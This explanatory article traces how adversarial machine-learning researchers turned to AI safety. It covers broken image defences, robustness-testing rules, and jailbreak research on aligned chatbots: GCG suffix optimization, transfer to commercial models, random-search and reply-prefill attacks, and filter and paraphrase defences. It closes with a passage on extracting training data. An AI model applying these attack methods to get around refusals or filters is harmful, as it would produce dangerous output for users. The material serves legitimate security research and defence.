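# How adversarial machine-learning and security researchers entered AI safety: jailbreaks, model extraction and the testing of safeguards

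## Adversarial examples and the rules for testing a defence

Adversarial machine learning studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack. It centres on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model behave wrongly. For about ten years, researchers in the field worked mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2023 a number of them turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This led them to questions in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They attacked chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, extracted training data and parameters from commercial systems, and re-tested safeguards that other researchers had described as robust.

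Adversarial machine-learning and security researchers brought rules for testing defences to AI safety. The rules came from research on images, where published defences kept failing. Attacks are also easiest to understand with images.

### How an attack on an image classifier works

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ takes an image $x$ and gives each class a score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the scores are when the correct class is $y$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image to raise the loss:

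$$\max_{x'} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The constraint means no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that digital images usually use for brightness. A person looking at the result sees the same picture.

To find the change, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel the direction, brighter or darker, that makes the loss go up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step of full size in that direction:

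$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

A stronger attack takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one pulls the image back inside the bound, an operation written $\Pi$. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this version, projected gradient descent or PGD, and it became the standard tool:

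$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why invisible changes are enough to fool a classifier by using a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the total therefore grows with $n$, even though each value changes by only $\varepsilon$.

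Suppose a classifier takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and computes a weighted sum of them. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a cat scores +1.5. An attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the total by only about 0.00063, but all 3,072 together reduce it by 1.93, so the score falls to −0.43 and the label becomes "dog". Random noise of the same size, which raises or lowers each value with equal probability, typically moves the total by only about 0.035 because the changes mostly cancel. A classifier's stability under random noise is therefore very weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

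The effect is just as strong on real data. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after the one-step attack. The attack used a bound of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. Deeper networks did little better.

These attacks need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just the top label. This makes an attack harder, but the attacker can still estimate the gradient from many queries, or create adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the original, since an example that fools one model often fools another.

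### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

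One detection method added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier and trained it on attacked pictures. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner made without accounting for the detector. When they ran the same attack on the network with the extra class included, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture was only about 10% larger than before.

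The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged a picture when the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. The quantity they were optimising varied too widely in size for gradient descent to handle, so they rewrote it to require the picture to fool many randomised copies of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a working defence. Carlini and Wagner still described this detector as "not completely broken", because on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it forced changes five times as large, though still imperceptible.

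A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the defences owed their apparent strength to gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly.

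Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading. An attack that follows the gradient to increase the loss then fails, even though the misclassified images close to the original all still exist. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this can happen without any change in the classifier's decisions. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant leaves every decision, and therefore every weakness, the same, but it pushes the classifier's stated confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

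Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to 0.66 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient vanishes. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards unchanged, and replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation only when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack. The paper proposing thermometer encoding had reported 50% accuracy under attack at a bound of 0.031, roughly 8/255; the new attack reduced this to 0%. For defences that relied on randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. The paper proposing one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible". The attack reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

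Masking leaves signs that a tester can check for. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is malfunctioning. The same is true when a one-step attack beats an iterated one, when random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none, or when an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.

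Two of the nine defences showed no masking, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its claimed accuracy. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Madry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 bound, the best result of the defences tested on that data, but an attacker could still get a wrong answer on more than half the pictures.

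### The rules

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into written guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group included people from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and several had both built and broken defences.

The guidance begins with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. Researchers who try to refute the claim must also stay within the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

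Carlini and colleagues adopted a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for military ciphers in 1883, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Only the cipher's key is kept secret. A defence for a classifier may also rely on a secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the classifier. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The principle also explains why they prefer white-box testing, since a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will survive one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

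An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. In static evaluation, the tester instead runs a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. Those attacks were tuned on older defences, so their failure against a new one may mean only that they do not fit it. Carlini and colleagues considered static results of "very limited utility". The 2017 paper on detectors had included attackers unaware of the defence only to show that some detectors failed even then. According to the 2019 guidance, Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this explicit and discouraged others from citing the paper to support testing against such attackers.

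A defence is robust only if no attack within the threat model works, so one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks cannot prove it, however many there are. Random testing cannot prove it either, because a system that fails once in a billion inputs has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials. Attacks also often fail for mundane reasons, such as a bad step size or too few iterations. Researchers who build a defence therefore have to try in earnest to break it. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some classifiers, but in 2019 they covered only small changes to the specific images that someone had checked.

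The last rule, to release code and trained models, saves other researchers from having to re-implement a defence before testing it. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors of 2017, even after writing to the authors. In the ICLR study, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### Thirteen more defences, and an attempt at a standard test

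The guidance led more researchers to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer defences were therefore sound. They chose thirteen from the leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

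Circumventing a defence meant reducing its accuracy well below what the original paper claimed, though not always to zero. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how many defences fail in general. It does show that researchers can attempt an adaptive attack without carrying out a good one. Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with techniques that were already in the literature.

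One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it kept the largest values and set the rest to zero, so that even small changes in the input made the loss jump. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They shared their findings with the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

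Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but in the same year Croce and Hein, at Tübingen, introduced an automated test called AutoAttack. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance could produce poor evaluations, and they wanted a test that needed no skill to run. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one of them with a loss function that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third searches for the smallest change to the picture that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

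Croce and Hein ran the combination of four attacks on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences with a random component. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against one of the attacks but 40.22% against all four together, which shows the value of mixing attacks.

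Both groups tested k-Winners-Take-All, so the standard test can be roughly compared with the tailored one. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, mostly through its gradient-free component, while the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. The reported accuracies differ slightly, so the groups probably didn't test the same trained network, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. An automatic test can therefore show that a defence's claimed accuracy is false and still make a useless defence look partly effective.

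Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the final one. It caught on in that role. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 models, alongside the best known accuracy figure for each. This shared test made image defences comparable, but nothing as standardised was available for language models.

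### From pictures to text

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. It produces answers by repeating this prediction. Unlike a classifier, it has no fixed list of possible outputs and no single task on which to score it.

After that first training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. This is called refusal training. In papers on attacks, an "aligned model" is one trained this way, regardless of how it behaves under attack. Other safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and changes to the weights.

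A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or built it to refuse. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on the state of the field, compares jailbreaks with adversarial images, their closest counterpart, and the differences are instructive. An image attacker has to keep changes within a bound such as 8/255, because painting a dog over a cat would prove nothing. A jailbreaker may type anything, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt. An image attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds only if someone judges the answer harmful. Text is also made of separate units that can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a much poorer guide to finding an attack.

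In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document. When a user asks a model to read it, the model follows the hidden instructions against the user's interest, for instance by passing on private data. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so a model that never gave its own user a harmful answer could still be highly vulnerable to injection.

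### Two research communities

The people who broke the image defences came from computer security and mainstream machine learning. Carlini and Wagner worked at Berkeley, Athalye and Mądry at MIT, Tramèr at Stanford, and Goodfellow at Google, which Carlini had joined by 2019. They published at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML and at security venues. The paper on the ten detectors appeared at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. Its funders were the US Air Force's research office, Intel, Qualcomm and a cybersecurity centre backed by the Hewlett Foundation.

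Carlini and colleagues gave mostly practical reasons for studying adversarial examples. They listed attackers who want to get past a spam filter, a malware detector or an ad-blocker, and admitted in a footnote that fooling a self-driving car, a much-repeated example, might offer real criminals little profit. They also wanted to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone is attacking it, and to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception.

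In the years before 2023, alignment researchers mostly asked how to build a system that pursues what its developers intend, especially once such systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. The danger they had in mind came from the goals the system itself had learned, and didn't require an outsider trying to break it. Much of the discussion took place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and in preprints and company reports, though some of the work went to the same machine-learning conferences. Refusal training grew out of a method from alignment research for training systems on human preferences, which Paul Christiano and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2017.

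Adversarial machine learning and AI safety were never completely separate. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated the detectors from seven papers, one of which was by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. Five years later Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

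## The first optimized attacks on aligned chatbots, 2023

By early 2023, users had found many jailbreaks for ChatGPT by hand. One early trick was to pose as a researcher on language-model harms and ask for examples of what a model should never say. These anecdotes showed that refusal training could fail, but they gave researchers little to measure. In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied methods from research on attacking image models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They asked whether an aligned model still behaves well when an attacker uses optimization to construct the worst possible input.

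Seven of the eleven authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, and another was Tramèr, by then at ETH Zurich. They justified the question partly by citing some alignment researchers' belief that sufficiently advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk to humanity. If that belief is right, an attack that works on such a model even once could be devastating.

### Strong alignment or weak attacks?

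Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure worst-case behaviour, so they let the attacker use any input that worked, including gibberish. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), but only inside the user's message. Chatbot software adds a fixed marker after that message to show that the model's turn has begun, and the attacker could not change this marker. This made the attack harder than in the closest earlier work, where the attacker controlled the text right up to the model's output.

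Carlini and colleagues chose toxic output as the attacker's goal because a program can check for it with a list of words. Optimizing for toxicity directly is awkward, since many different replies would count and the attacker would have to generate each one before scoring it. They therefore optimized the attack to make the reply begin with a chosen harmful text, whose probability can be computed in a single pass through the model. They found that a model that starts a reply this way goes on producing harmful text without further help from the attacker.

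They ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. GPT-2, an older model, had neither chat nor alignment training. The version of LLaMA they used could chat, but its developers had made no explicit attempt to align it. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. With the adversarial tokens after the question, the easier of two placements, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA's rates were 16%, 10% and 1%. The lower rates on Vicuna suggest that its alignment training worked.

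The results for the harder placement, with the adversarial tokens before the question, already gave some reason for doubt. ARCA reached 67% on GPT-2 but only 2% on LLaMA, which had no alignment training to overcome. In his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini said that either the attack was bad or the alignment had worked.

To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases for which they knew a successful input existed. They started with text fragments that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". They then placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each fragment and recorded GPT-2's prediction. A few sequences changed it. After "The first name [Barack", for example, the model is likely to close the bracket instead. For each test, they chose a target token with a probability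 of about one in a million. Brute force had found at least one sequence that produced this token, and the attack had to find that sequence or another that did the same.

ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases with known solutions, and GBDA solved 3.1%. When Carlini and colleagues let the attacks change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. They ran this test only on GPT-2 because brute force on larger models required too much computation, but GPT-2 was also the easiest of the three models to attack. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, they could not be used to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, and their failure on Vicuna was no evidence that it was safe. The test did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, since the target tokens were harmless and nobody had yet found text that reliably broke the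 aligned model.

### Attacks through images

To get around the weakness of text attacks, Carlini and colleagues turned to multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Such a model converts a picture into vectors, lists of numbers like those it uses to represent words, and passes them to the language model. Because pixels can change by small amounts, an attacker can follow the gradient from the opening of the reply back to the picture. The researchers started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, with the same objective as before.

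The attack succeeded every time on three open systems, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The first two contained Vicuna, the model that had resisted the text attacks. When asked to write a vile letter to a neighbour, one system wrote a polite complaint, but with an adversarial picture attached it wrote a stream of abuse. When attacked, it also explained how to get away with murder, though the advice was poor. Carlini and colleagues attributed the poor advice to the small model's limited ability and expected a better model to give more harmful answers.

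The image results prove that some vectors make an aligned language model misbehave, but text may not be able to do the same because it can only reach the vectors that correspond to actual tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that an improved text attack might induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned model.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later Carlini and Nasr were among six researchers who published such an attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Zou and Wang were affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which also supplied computing resources, so the work came from both the security and safety communities.

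GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually of 20 tokens, which the attacker optimizes. The target is a reply that opens by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Write $r$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

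The restatement matters because, if the attacker targeted only the word "Sure", the search could find a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Even with the restatement, the objective is only a proxy for compliance, since a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse or write something useless.

Finding an effective suffix is difficult because there are so many possible changes to test. LLaMA-type models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows roughly 640,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all at every step would take far too long. GCG uses gradients to shortlist swaps. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token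 took the position.

GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 candidate swaps. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. So the program picks 512 of the candidates at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss, which is the greedy part of the method. It then computes new gradients and repeats, typically for 500 steps.

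Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over 25 requests to find one suffix that works on many requests. They started with a single request and added another each time the suffix worked on all those already included. They could also sum over several models, as long as the models split text into tokens the same way.

GCG was similar to an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which chooses one position at each step and looks for a better token there. GCG instead compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on AdvBench, their new collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. On the hardest task, getting the model to output one exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, Meta's more thoroughly trained chat model, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. When one suffix had to work on 100 requests that the search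 had not used, GCG succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

AutoPrompt, an older search method, also reached 98% on Vicuna in that last test, but only 35% on Llama 2. It was enough to break Vicuna when the goal was an agreeable opening instead of an exact text, and GCG's better search made a difference mainly on Llama 2, the harder model. The June conjecture had turned out to be right, at least for Vicuna.

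### How far the suffixes transferred

GCG became famous for its results on commercial chatbots, whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They trained suffixes on the open model Vicuna, in some runs together with another open model, Guanaco, and pasted them into the commercial chatbots. The attack success rates over 388 requests, in percent, were as follows.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
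|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, trained on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the bottom row, a request counts as broken if any of the suffixes succeeded, so the figures there apply to an attacker who can try several. For PaLM 2, Google's model, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies to each input and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. Elsewhere in the paper they give slightly higher figures for the OpenAI models, including 53.6% for GPT-4.

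Zou and colleagues were cautious about explaining why the suffixes transferred. One possible reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its imitator than between unrelated models, and in his talk Carlini called Vicuna an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT. Vicuna's training would explain why GPT-3.5 was so much more vulnerable to the suffixes than Claude 2. Claude 2's chat interface also appeared to filter requests before they reached the model, though the researchers got past the filter in at least one case by first playing a word game that replaced key terms. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the requests, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

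Before publishing, the researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected their specific examples to stop working but argued that the underlying weakness would be harder to remove. After ten years of research, defences against adversarial images were still costly and narrow, and developers rarely used them.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found the transfer less dependable than the earlier paper's title implied. They trained new suffixes with the same combinations of source models and tested them on 13 open models. Transfer was inconsistent, and worst on models whose safety training had used human or AI preferences rather than only examples of good answers. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, adding the suffixes did not, on average, raise the success rate above that of the plain request.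 Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, though they could not rule out that OpenAI had patched it.

Meade and colleagues also had trouble attacking preference-trained models directly. Three suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only four points. Zou and colleagues had used a simpler automatic check for harmful replies, which explains some of the difference between the two papers, but much of it seems to come from luck in the search. Meade and colleagues claimed only that GCG did not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes were impossible.

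Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured this variation on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each optimized for one request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Successful suffixes acted on the formatting tokens just before the model's reply, where they largely displaced the influence of the harmful request. Suffixes that dominated those tokens more strongly worked on more requests. When the researchers blocked information flowing from the suffix to those tokens, the attack consistently failed. Most attacks failed even when the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves, so the suffix did more than force the word "Sure".

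### Simple defences

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to filter out prompts that contain gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, September 2023) tested this idea and several others adapted from image research.

Their filter used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the filter computes

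$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and rejects the prompt if the value is above a threshold. A second version computes the same average over windows of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage can't hide a short strange one. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every unmodified AdvBench request. Between them, the two filters caught practically every GCG prompt on five open models.

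They then made the attack adaptive by adding perplexity to its loss, so that it would search for suffixes that were both effective and fluent. GCG could not satisfy both goals, although on images they would have expected an optimizer to "quickly melt through" such a combined objective. In the best variant, with a suffix of ten tokens, the attack jailbroke the model 52% of the time, and only 32% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter. The filter also flagged nearly one in ten harmless prompts, which would be intolerable if the system simply rejected them.

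Paraphrasing also worked well. When ChatGPT reworded each prompt before it reached the model, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% with no attack. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by about 10 to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed how an attacker with access to the paraphrasing model could get around this defence. They used GCG to find an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser output a chosen adversarial string word for word. Splitting words into unusual tokens, a milder measure, helped less, and the attack still succeeded 52% of the time on Vicuna.

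Adversarial training, the defence that had held up best on images, did almost nothing. Developers of image models generate new attacks throughout training, but Jain and colleagues could not do this with GCG because a single suffix could take hours to generate on several processors. They trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Jain and colleagues' interpretation of these results centred on how much computation the attack required. One GCG run took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that the attack needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They argued that researchers should limit an attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the change, and should take seriously defences whose details the attacker does not know. An attacker who has a model's weights can remove the refusals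 by further training and doesn't need a suffix. This approach departed from the white-box standard of the image literature, and whether it was justified depended on whether someone would develop a much better text optimizer, which Jain and colleagues left open. If someone did, the security of language models would look as bleak as that of image classifiers.

### Simple attacks

The reply came in April 2024 with *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which used no gradients. The three researchers, all at EPFL in Lausanne, had helped to develop Square Attack, the random-search component of AutoAttack, and they applied random search to text.

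The researchers first inserted each harmful request into a handwritten prompt template. If the template alone failed, they added a suffix of 25 tokens, changed a few of them at random, and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This search needs only the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI had made available to its customers. For difficult requests, they started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

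The attack had a 100% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests for nearly every model tested. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the highest possible score. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone had a 0% success rate. Random search raised the rate to about 50%, and starting from an earlier suffix raised it to 100%. Published results for GCG on the three sizes of Llama 2 were 54%, 30% and 38%, though the last two came from a different set of requests and a different judge.

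The Center for AI Safety had adversarially trained its model R2D2 against GCG, which then succeeded against it only 6% of the time. The template with random search succeeded 12% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that the training had taught R2D2 to refuse prompts in one format, a request followed by a suffix. They switched to a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This succeeded 90% of the time, and 100% with random search added. The same prompt was less effective on other models, including Llama 2.

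Anthropic did not reveal output probabilities for its Claude models, so random search could not work on them directly. But its interface let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, so an attacker could supply the affirmative opening without any search. Combined with the template, this method was counted as successful on every request for every Claude model tested. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts per request, and GPT-4 wrongly counted several of its refusals or harmless answers as successes.

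Andriushchenko and colleagues at EPFL attacked models without added detectors and only suggested that their methods would also work on systems that had them. They therefore did not test their attacks against the perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues. But their prompt template broke GPT-3.5 every time without a suffix, and a filter that looks for gibberish is unlikely to flag readable instructions. Jain and colleagues had said that the future of defences depended on progress in text optimizers. The EPFL results showed that an attacker could make up for a weak optimizer by writing a good prompt and studying the target. Since no single method worked on all the models, Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing with even a large fixed collection of attacks could seriously overestimate robustness.

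### Automated attacks in 2026

Developers have since replaced all the models these percentages describe, and researchers now use GCG mainly as a baseline for other attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted it to prompt injection against AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as e-mail. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on the open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for a black-box method in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another. Injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and the black-box method succeeded only about 5% of the time even with direct access to GPT-5.

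Language models also lack a counterpart to AutoAttack, according to Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which the companies behind the most capable models keep secret, and they can't follow a gradient through a system with separate filters. In the paper's comparison, GCG succeeded on 53% of requests against an undefended Llama 3 model, but on only 0%, 10% and 2% against three defended versions. The researchers' own attack, which trains a language model to write the prompts, succeeded on 62%, 55% and 57% against those versions. Human checking lowered some of these scores, because automatic judges count too many answers as harmful, but the attack still did much better than the older methods. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed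 filter, its success rate was 85% or more as measured by the automatic judge. The researchers had first considered testing OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for such testing.

GCG's near-zero scores on defended models raise the same doubt as ARCA's 8% on Vicuna. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) gives a particularly clear example from a Llama 3 model with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. Standard GCG found no suffix that worked across prompts, even with more computing power. A variant that also used versions of the model saved during the defence's training found suffixes that succeeded 75.3% of the time with a single attempt.

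## Extracting training data and model weights from commercial systems

A weak test can also make a model appear to keep its training data private. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and an attacker who gets a model to reproduce that text may obtain personal details or copyrighted writing. In 2023 and 2024, several of the researchers who had attacked aligned chatbots tried to extract training data and model weights, both of which AI companies keep secret.

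### Checking a model's output against the web

In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and others extracted about 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, roughly 0.00001% of its training set, and confirmed them with manual web searches. Other researchers measured memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduced the rest word for word. By that measure many models had memorised about 1% of their training data, but only someone who already has the data can run the test.

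*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) investigated why the two figures were so far apart. Either attackers without the training data could extract very little of it from a model, or models had been producing plenty of it and nobody could tell.

The researchers started with nine open models whose training data was public. They prompted each one with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens per model, and searched the training data for the same text. A passage counted as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose this threshold by comparing new news articles with older datasets, finding no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubling that number. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the models' output was memorised, and every model produced at least 365,000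 different 50-token sequences from its training data. The attack was the same as in 2021, so most of the gap between the two sets of results came from the earlier difficulty of checking the output.

To test models whose training data was secret, the team combined four public datasets into a searchable nine-terabyte collection of web text. A long passage that appears both in a model's output and in this collection almost certainly came from the training data. The method misses any training text that the collection lacks, so it gives a lower bound on how much memorised text a model outputs. When the researchers checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by hand with Google, they found memorised text in 150, compared with only 70 when they searched the collection.

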